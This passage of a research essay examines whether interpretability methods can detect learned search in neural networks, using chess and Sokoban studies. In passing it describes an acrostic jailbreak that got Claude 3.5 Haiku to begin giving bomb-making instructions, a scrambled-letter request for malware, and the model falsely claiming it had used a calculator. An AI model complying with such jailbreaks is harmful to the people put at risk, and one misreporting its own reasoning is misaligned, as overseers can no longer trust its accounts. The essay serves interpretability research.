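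Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged the best number of active features to be around 200 in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many published dictionaries use fewer than 100. The main evidence that using too few makes the features wrong comes from artificial data, built on the assumption that activations are sums of separate directions. In the two language models, detecting known concepts from a few features also worked best with around 200 active, although the two estimates did not match exactly.

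Wide dictionaries have a related problem. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies the standard objective, which penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 4. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 7. A single feature pointing along their sum reproduces the activation equally well, with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. With enough width, training therefore tends to replace combinations with dedicated features, and in the limit each activation can have its own feature.

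This could make a search look like pattern detection. If one direction represented the rook's move to e8 and the other the knight's capture, a wide dictionary might contain a single feature for positions in which both occur. A researcher looking at the examples that activate it would see rooks, back ranks and knights on f6, and would reasonably call it a pattern detector. This is only a possibility, because Dorrell does not discuss search and the theory describes ideal solutions that real training only approaches.

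Dorrell also works out which missing features an ideal dictionary can leave in the error. A feature can stay there if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is inactive. But if "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, and the dictionary has a feature for "dog", the best solution mixes the labrador direction into the dog feature. By the same reasoning, a variable that the network uses only in chess positions might be mixed into a general chess feature instead of being left in the error.

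A dictionary made of single directions can similarly cover the circles described in the studies of addition with many features that each respond to one part of a circle. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on how Llama-3.1-8B represents years. Most of the dictionaries in those experiments learned some features selective for the last digit and others for the decade. Reading those features one at a time would suggest a list of digit rules even if the network used the whole curve.

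### What else the error could contain

Sparse dictionaries would leave a large reconstruction error in a network that searches, but also in one made entirely of heuristics. Even for simple facts about the board in game-playing networks, dictionaries recover less than linear classifiers do. So an unexplained 20 or 30% of the variance barely changes the odds that a network searches. But it does weaken the case for concluding that a network doesn't search because an analysis of the reconstruction x̂ found no search, since that analysis omits part of the network's working state.

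The error would bias the literature only if it hid search more often than it hid heuristics. The best reason to suspect this is that a search has to represent several candidates and their consequences together, while a sparsity penalty discourages using many features at once. This argument is untested, and the reuse of variables across many positions counts against it.

There is evidence for both of the more ordinary explanations of the remaining error, unlearned features and noise. The success of linear prediction suggests unlearned features, which could be thousands of further heuristics. Noise may account for some of the rest. Gao and colleagues found that their curves fitted much better when they included a constant error that no dictionary size would remove, and they suggested unstructured noise as one possible cause. They also trained dictionaries on random noise. The exponents they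 measured imply that ten times as many features would reduce the error by about 45% on GPT-2 small's activations but by only about 9% on the noise.

The three-part model classifies the error by form rather than function, so it cannot be used to tell whether any of the error is search. A network could store a candidate move as a sparse feature that the dictionary had not learned, or spread the scores of several moves over a dense part of the activation. In either case, Engels and colleagues would have counted the variables correctly without identifying what they were for.

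An experiment could test the purpose directly, using positions on which a simple pattern and a search disagree. Researchers would first run the network on a position A without the knight and a position B with the knight on f6. They would then build a hybrid activation,

x̂(A) + e(B),

which keeps the features from A and takes only the error from B. If the network stops moving its rook to e8, the error carries information about the knight's reply. As a control, the researchers would insert errors from other positions without the knight, since any foreign error might disturb the move.

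That result would still fit a heuristic with an exception for knights. To distinguish search from such a heuristic, researchers would need to find at least two candidate moves represented in the error, each with its own predicted reply and score. Making the reply to one candidate worse should change the network's choice only when another candidate now scores higher. The same change should have the same effect on positions unlike those in training. Repeating the test with dictionaries trained from different random starts would help rule out fitting errors specific to one dictionary.

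Experiments so far have tested parts of this chain. When Engels and colleagues added components of the error back into the model, they measured loss on general text rather than a choice between alternatives. Earlier work had suggested that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, because they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies found that this gap disappeared when the random changes were replaced with the difference between two real activations. The extra damage is therefore not evidence that the error contains an especially important mechanism.

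*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) comes closest to showing what the error contains. It trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and compared them with the general-purpose dictionaries Engels and colleagues used. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. Some of what the general dictionaries missed was therefore ordinary linear structure that became learnable once medical language was common in the training data. The same method could be applied to text that requires a model to plan, such as chess problems or route-finding, and the newly learned features could then be put through the candidate-move test.

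## What circuit analyses leave out

A sparse dictionary supplies parts, which researchers must connect into an account of how the network reached its output. That account can miss a search even when the dictionary is good. Researchers may get no explanation for the prompts on which the network searches, explain a prompt but leave out the steps in which the search happens, or report an average score that hides the inputs on which their circuit fails.

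### Prompts without an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhyming words. Their rough personal judgement is that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and they call these examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limitations of their tools.

Even if none of the explained prompts had involved search, the model could still have searched on anywhere from 0 to 75% of all the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. So it matters whether the analysis fails on the prompts where a model would be expected to search. They list six kinds of failure but do not discuss search in that list, so the last column below is an inference from the definition of search.

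| Prompts on which the graphs fail | Reason | Is search more likely here? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with no single decisive token | A graph explains one output token | Yes, if the model compares options over several sentences |
| Prompts longer than about 100 tokens | Engineering limits, and graphs with more steps | Probably, because problems that reward planning often take long to state |
| Long chains of internal steps | Tracing loses information at every step | Yes |
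| Obscure names or scrambled text | The dictionary lacks the relevant features | Unclear |
| Questions about why the model did not do something | The graph omits inactive features | Yes, because a search rejects options |
| Answers that copy a word from the prompt | The graph shows only a link from the word to its copy | No, if the model simply copies |

Circuit analyses have difficulty explaining why a model didn't do something, as one jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) shows. The prompt had Haiku spell "bomb" from the first letters of four words and explain how to make one, and Haiku began to comply. The graphs for its first words contained features for bombs and for giving instructions, but they couldn't show why Haiku hadn't refused. Lindsey and colleagues compared several prompts and guessed that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request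 to make something. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature, the model refused at once. They could explain the missing refusal only after forming a hypothesis about a feature that was absent from the graph. A researcher who wanted to know why a chess network didn't move its rook to e8 would have the same difficulty.

Reasoning spread over many tokens may need a different kind of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that circuits are not the only way to describe a network. In the 1990s, researchers sorted the internal activations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time, into a limited number of states, then described each network as a machine that moves between those states. Unlike an attribution graph, which covers one token, such a description covers a whole sequence.

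Researchers also favour short prompts because circuit analysis is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

On balance, the list suggests that the unexplained prompts involve more search than the explained ones. But copying is common and shallow, and obscure names probably call for memorised facts, so some of the unexplained computation is shallow too. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many prompts failed for each reason, so nobody can calculate the size of the bias from their account. Their method can also reveal unexpected look-ahead, as it did with the rhymes.

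### From the model to the graph

To build an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose features each read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substitute these features for the MLP layers and keep the original attention layers, which gives a replacement model.

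In tests on a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The tests included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens.

A replacement model that differs from the original half the time can't reliably explain any one answer, so the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the local version adds back the reconstruction error so that every MLP output matches the original. It also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt.

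The local model matches the original model's output by construction. If the features reproduced none of the MLP output, the error term would equal all of it, and the match would still be perfect.

Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and so does each reconstruction error. The connection from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two on that prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. For example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 3 units from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node. An error node has no incoming connections, so nobody can trace that last unit any further back.

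Sometimes most of the nodes are error nodes. In one test, a prompt used scrambled letters to ask for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request.

In a more typical graph, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or the prompt, and the rest from error nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because influence that passes through an error node at any step can't be traced further. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence could be traced through two steps and 33% through five. A search that proposes a move, predicts the reply and scores the result would therefore be harder to trace than a rule that goes straight from a pattern to a move.

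Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. In one example, their default setting left 55 nodes, while a gentler one left 236. Pruning could remove evidence of search. A move that the network considered and rejected may add little to the score of the move it chose, so the rejected move's features could be pruned. The remaining graph would then look like a direct route from the position to the chosen move.

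Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shallower than it was. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. One prompt asked for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The separate transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. Most of that path was repetition, so the merged graph is easier to read and loses little.

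Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through several layers, which the merged graph cannot show. The number of steps in such a graph is therefore a poor measure of how many steps the model took.

The researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences between the two models' effects grew considerably over later layers. The researchers also usually tried the change at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. These tests support the general outline of the published mechanisms but are weaker evidence about long chains of steps.

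A computation's absence from a graph is even weaker evidence. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed what looked like a guess and no calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a computation they were unable to see.

### When the choice happens in attention

An attention head determines which earlier positions to read and what information to carry from them. Attribution graphs include the information but treat the choice of positions as fixed.

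In simplified form, a head compares a vector q at the current position with a vector kᵢ at each earlier position i. The weight it gives to position i is

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ).

Suppose a chess network has stored three candidate moves at three earlier positions, and the products q · kᵢ reflect how good each move is. Products of 4, 2 and 1 give weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The head has compared three candidates and mostly selected the best, which is the last stage of a search. In an attribution graph, the 84% would be a constant. The graph would show the chosen move passing to the output, just as it would if the head always read the first candidate regardless of its quality.

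Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that are active on correct options, and experiments showed that these features were crucial to the answer, but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

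In the jailbreak example, Haiku stopped giving instructions when it began a new sentence with "However". Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features that mark a new sentence. With attention held fixed, the model refused even more directly, but when attention could change as well, it kept complying. An analysis with fixed attention therefore left out the part of the mechanism that determined whether the model refused.

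Holding attention fixed also hides simple rules. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with a head that attends to whatever followed the same word earlier. This is a well-known heuristic, but the graph shows only that "Sally" was copied from earlier in the text.

Still, this limitation affected which results were published. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention was not responsible for the crux of the computation, and that in many other cases their graphs were "essentially useless". If models often compare options through attention, this choice made search less likely to appear in the published examples. Attention heads do perform part of the look-ahead in one chess-playing network.

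Circuit analyses could in principle include attention. The product q · kᵢ splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. With about 100 active features at each position, each head has about 10,000 pairs for every two positions. A comparison may also be spread over several heads, so studying heads one at a time could mislead. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries on the attention layers to make the pairs manageable, and they consider attention one of the most important problems for future work.

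### What an average can hide

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers raise a separate problem, because researchers usually judge them by an average over many prompts. For a task with one right and one wrong answer, let M(x) be the margin by which the full model prefers the right answer on prompt x, and C(x) the margin when only the circuit is working. A common formula for faithfulness is

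faithfulness = average of C(x) / average of M(x).

If every prompt has the same margin, a circuit that scores 0.99 on 97% of prompts and 0 on the other 3% averages 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.96, the same as a circuit that scores 0.96 on every prompt. The mean of 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues reported for arithmetic could reflect either pattern. In a chess network, the failing 3% could be the positions with a knight on f6, where the rule for the rook move is not enough and the network has to search.

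The formula also gives less weight to close decisions. Suppose the full model's margin is 5 on the 97% of prompts where the rule is enough and 1 on the 3% where two moves are nearly equally good. The same circuit would then score 0.98, although it still fails on every prompt that needs search.

Taking the ratio for each prompt before averaging would restore the figure to 0.96, but the ratio can become enormous when the full model's margin is close to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports ratios of tens of thousands of percent on some prompts in a retest of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

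Even without these extremes, the middle half of the scores for single sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched GPT-2 small on average partly because scores above 100% offset very low ones, but it did not match the model on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report the worst case along with the average.

The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. They can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over other prompts, or insert its value from a contrasting prompt. They can do this to whole components or single connections, and at every token or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

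With the original method, the circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the whole model's preference for the right name, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis disabled single connections at particular tokens, and its median score was well over 100%. In that test, the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so the parts outside the circuit must normally reduce that preference.

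There may be no single correct way to decide which connections belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, which excludes the connection from the circuit, but it is included if the test is to set the value to zero, because that destroys the information. Three automatic methods appeared to make mistakes when judged against the circuit defined by zeroing, but all three perfectly matched the circuit defined by the test they used themselves.

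Inserting activations from another prompt could miss search machinery that works the same way on every prompt. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to set activations to zero instead if they want the Mary-and-John circuit to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all. The same reasoning would apply to machinery that makes a network compare moves. But zeroing can put a network into states it never normally enters, so its effects are harder to interpret.

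### Backup components

Faithfulness shows whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, but not whether the rest of the network contains another mechanism for it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their circuit for completeness and minimality.

Let F be the average margin, M the full model and C the circuit. The circuit is complete if removing any set K of its parts has the same effect on the circuit as on the full model:

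F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K).

A circuit is minimal if, for each part v, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v noticeably changes the score of the circuit without K. The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, which form about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can test only some of them.

These tests are needed because networks can have backup components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that took over copying names. If a chess network has both a pattern R and a search S for the rook move, removing either one changes nothing in ordinary positions, because the other still works. Removing one part at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

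A circuit containing only R would also score 100% for faithfulness, but it would fail the completeness test. When R is removed from both, the circuit is empty and scores 0, but the full network still finds the move through S.

The test shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. The backup could be a second pattern. In GPT-2 small, it was more heads that copy names, which isn't evidence of search. Researchers also won't see the gap unless the sets they remove include R.

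### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

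Many different parts of this network computed the function perfectly on their own. Within a single part, there were also several consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons.

They then worked in the opposite direction, writing down two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Each algorithm achieved a perfect score in several places in the network.

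Different algorithms can compute exclusive or (XOR) using different steps. For example, one might check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another might check whether only the first input is true, then whether only the second is, and return true if either check succeeds.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart. A language model's behaviour over thousands of varied prompts would rule out more explanations, but a larger network also has far more places where an algorithm might fit. The result proves that the usual criteria can fail to identify a single explanation, but it does not show how often they fail in large models.

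The evidence from larger networks is less direct. In a review of earlier work, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts for a behaviour. It also cites evidence that explanations can look faithful on the prompts used to find them but fail on others. These differences could come from noise in the method, so they don't prove that several circuits are equally good.

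Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. For some purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts what a network does and lets people control it. That standard is too weak to determine whether a network searches, because rules and a search can produce the same outputs on all the familiar inputs.

Méloux and colleagues also note that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Someone who tests only a set of rules and gets a perfect score has little reason to test a search algorithm too. Likewise, a perfect score for a search algorithm would not rule out a set of rules that fits equally well.

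## Studies designed to find search, and the opposite bias

A few teams chose networks they already suspected of planning, gave them problems where planning helps, and built experiments around the hypothesis that the networks look ahead. These studies are the best evidence that training can produce look-ahead, and perhaps search, but their choice of cases creates the opposite selection bias, in favour of finding these abilities.

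### A chess network without its search program

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network that proposes moves, without the search program. From here on, "Leela" means this network. It has 15 layers and, by their count, 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. It chooses a move in a single forward pass. A bot that plays this way on the website Lichess has reached a rating above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

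Leela is a transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can patch the activations of one square at a time.

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position, because people also handle many positions by rule of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They removed every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also removed the puzzles that Leela failed, because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for in its activations. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

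In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as a move here, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4, the square the rook moves to two turns later.

To test this by patching, the researchers tried small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. Crude pattern matching should give similar results on both versions of a puzzle, so any differences inside Leela between the two are more likely to concern the consequences of the moves.

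They measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set only the attention weight linking those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together usually had a much smaller effect.

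They also found 78 heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer continuations, they blocked information from leaving the third-move square through the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela computes what a rook could do from h4 before any rook is there. A sufficiently elaborate pattern could also use the line from h4 to the black king, so the experiment is stronger evidence against crude pattern matching than against pattern matching in general.

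When applied to the trained Leela network, a simple classifier that received the first move's square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a randomly initialised copy.

Together these experiments are good evidence of look-ahead but, as Jenner and colleagues state, not of search. The experiments followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Oddly, patching the square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, had little effect when that square differed from the first move's. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

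### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. The effect was small at the seventh move, where a classifier also did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Leela therefore looks ahead at most about seven moves, and usually fewer.

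L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This reuse would be unexpected in a network that had learned a separate rule for each depth. But L12H12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and a neighbouring head mattered more when it didn't, so Leela's look-ahead seems to consist of partly specialised components.

Cruz then looked for comparison between lines. He needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the two moves led to clear continuations on different squares. About 600 of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the full Lichess collection qualified. In these puzzles, patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

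A search would produce this result, but so would something simpler. Leela turns its scores for all legal moves into probabilities that add up to one. If two moves each have 50% and patching lowers the score of one by one unit, the other automatically rises to 73%. So the experiment shows that each candidate's score depends partly on how that candidate continues, and that Leela plays the candidate with the higher score. This comes close to search, but the experiment doesn't show whether the score reflects a judgement of where the line leads or the recognition of a familiar combination. Cruz concedes that he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

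### Look-ahead that finds the right move and loses it

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied these puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given one and read off the move that Leela would have played at that depth. In many failed puzzles, the move at a middle layer was the winning one, but later layers replaced it. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 that passed the same filters for difficulty, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

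The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on both sets. A classifier predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Patching the third-move square again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the one weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first had a larger effect than removing all the head's other weights.

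Most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Yet the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. The training procedure does not explain the mistake either, because the search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, and that its last layers apply it even where a sacrifice wins.

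They tested the idea by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations. A vector that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, added at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but caused Leela to fail 129 that it had previously solved. Random vectors helped far less.

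With the same vector, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The vector apparently makes Leela bolder in general, which helps in puzzles. The recovery rate is therefore better evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes than that look-ahead had found the answers. The best support for the look-ahead claim comes from a narrower test by Sandmann and colleagues, who took forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of them, the move no longer ranked first after the single L12H12 weight was cut.

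These results make poor play weaker evidence that a network doesn't look ahead. In many of the cases where Leela missed a mate in two, it had looked two turns ahead, though its moves alone would suggest otherwise. The same caution applies to language models. The Manhattan navigation model may have failed on closed streets because it had learned only a patchwork of local rules, or because something else in the network overrode a sound plan, and only an internal test can distinguish the two.

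The figures for the general set imply that only about 40% of Leela's failures were forgotten puzzles. In the rest, no layer had preferred the winning line, and Leela may not have looked far enough ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues' results also show a drawback of the original filter. Jenner and colleagues reasonably removed the failed puzzles, but this excluded thousands of positions where look-ahead was at work. Selecting for success can therefore hide look-ahead even in a study designed to find it.

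### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search program or a model of the game. The network is recurrent, meaning that it runs the same layers repeatedly, in this case three layers three times before every move, and keeps a memory from one step to the next.

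Classifiers trained on the network's activations could predict which way a box would leave a given square. They were right over 90% of the time for pushes up to 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the activations so that a classifier predicted a different direction, the box's actual direction changed in about half of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. The classifiers therefore detect a plan that the network uses.

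The plan also improves with time. Letting the network process the opening position for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without these extra steps, it sometimes walks in circles before making a push, and its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of how the same network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Wiping the stored values of the path channels at each step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to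 there being more path channels.

The network extends a plan with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours in the same way everywhere. A simplified example is a box in column 2 with its target in column 6 of the same row:

1. The network activates the "right" channel at the box (column 2) and beside the target (column 5).
2. A forward kernel spreads the activity from column 2 to column 3, because a box pushed right from column 2 arrives there.
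3. A backward kernel spreads it from column 5 to column 4, because a box has to pass through column 4 to reach column 5.
4. The two segments meet, and the "right" channel now marks the whole path.

Other kernels let a path turn a corner. If a path runs into a wall, the wall adds a negative value, which the kernels carry back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge, much as a conventional search program backtracks from a dead end.

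In a level built to offer two routes from the same square, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, but channels for different directions inhibit each other, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the weaker one. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents alternative routes and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

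| Part of the definition of search | Leela | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| A represented future step affects the present move | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes, for dozens of steps |
| Several candidates exist at once | Two lines, in about 600 selected puzzles | Two routes, in a level built to have them |
| Some criterion compares them | Scores that depend partly on each line's continuation | Strength of activity in the path channels |
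| One is chosen before acting | The move with the highest score | The route that suppresses the other |

By this definition, the Sokoban network does search, in a modest and local form. The weakest part of its search is the criterion for choosing between paths. Every step reduces the player's reward, but the strength of a path's activity does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner.

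In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, in which a search predicts the outcome of each plan and picks the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't track how much work a standard search algorithm would need. A year later, reading the weights of the same network revealed the competition between routes. Although the team was careful and was looking for search, they had missed much of the mechanism, partly because it took a different form from the one they tested for.

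The later paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The network plans towards targets, and the strength of its path channels works somewhat like an estimate of value. But Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and here the same numbers store both the path and its apparent value. Whether that counts as an explicit objective depends partly on how the term is defined. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the differences between this learned value and the training reward as benign.

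### Filters that favour look-ahead

The objections to studies of simple tasks also apply to these studies, but the bias runs in the opposite direction. Jenner and colleagues removed puzzles that a weak network could solve, which made look-ahead more common in their sample than in the original puzzles. As a hypothetical example, if Leela used look-ahead in 10% of the original puzzles, and the filter kept 10% of those and 1.7% of the rest, look-ahead would occur in about 40% of the sample. The filter would keep about 2.5% of all puzzles, as the real one did.

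Their choice of altered positions adds to the effect. They picked alterations that a shallow network tends to ignore, so heuristics that respond the same way to the original and altered positions would not show up in the patching results, even if those heuristics determined most of the network's output.

A puzzle can also be hard for a weak network without needing look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weaker network and can store far more patterns, so some of the 22,500 puzzles may be hard for the weaker network only because they require a rarer pattern.

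The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the final set, compared with 47% of the original collection. The evidence is weaker in the remaining puzzles, where removing the key weight in L12H12 had less effect than removing all its other weights. The study's clearest result therefore depends on a kind of position that the filter made more common.

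Jenner and colleagues openly report that they chose their thresholds by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and that they did not tune them on the interpretability results. A filter cannot create look-ahead in a network that has none, so the finding that Leela looks ahead still holds. But the filter does distort any impression of how often Leela looks ahead.

### Games, training targets and recurrence

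Chess and Sokoban reward look-ahead far more than most text does, and Jenner and colleagues list the choice of chess among their limitations.

Leela's training pushes in the same direction. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of a search program, so it had to approximate in one pass what the program found by examining many lines. Its input also supplies some of the information a search needs, by encoding for each square which other squares some piece could reach from it. Ordinary pretraining gives a language model neither advantage. The gap may be smaller for reasoning models. Sandmann and colleagues point out that these models also learn from the results of a search, because they try many chains of reasoning during training, which then makes the steps of the successful chains more likely.

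The Sokoban network's recurrence is a further advantage. The network plans by applying the same small update repeatedly, which recurrence lets it do with one set of weights. It can also carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. A standard language model would need a separate copy of the update in each layer to do this in a single forward pass, although it can also continue a computation over many tokens. Recurrence isn't necessary for look-ahead, since Leela has none, and Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan that affects behaviour in a Sokoban network without it. But recurrence makes the kind of repeated extension they found easier to learn, and probably easier to recognise.

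These games are also easier for researchers to study. Sokoban plans and chess moves involve specific squares on the board, so the researchers knew where in the network to look. If a language model weighed two ways of ending an argument, researchers would have no board positions to guide them.

### The pull towards clean algorithms

A separate bias favours mechanisms that are easy to state. Modular addition in tiny networks is the best example. Sandmann and colleagues list modular arithmetic first among the algorithms that networks have learned, and Taufeeque and colleagues give modular addition as an example of a thoroughly explained task, citing six papers.

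Modular addition is easy to study. With a modulus of 100, there are only 10,000 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one. The network does nothing else, and a line of trigonometry describes what it learned. The work on factual recall ended without a comparable explanation. If researchers mostly pursue and publish work on problems like modular addition, readers will get the impression that networks learn neat algorithms, even if most of what language models do looks more like factual recall.

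This bias can make networks look systematic without making them look as if they search, because a clean algorithm, such as one for modular addition, need not compare plans. It may also hide some search. Suppose a network generates candidate moves from learned patterns, looks a few turns ahead on two of them, and chooses between them with a heuristic that favours safety. It would be hard to present that network as either a bag of heuristics or a textbook algorithm. The three Leela studies suggest that Leela works somewhat like this.

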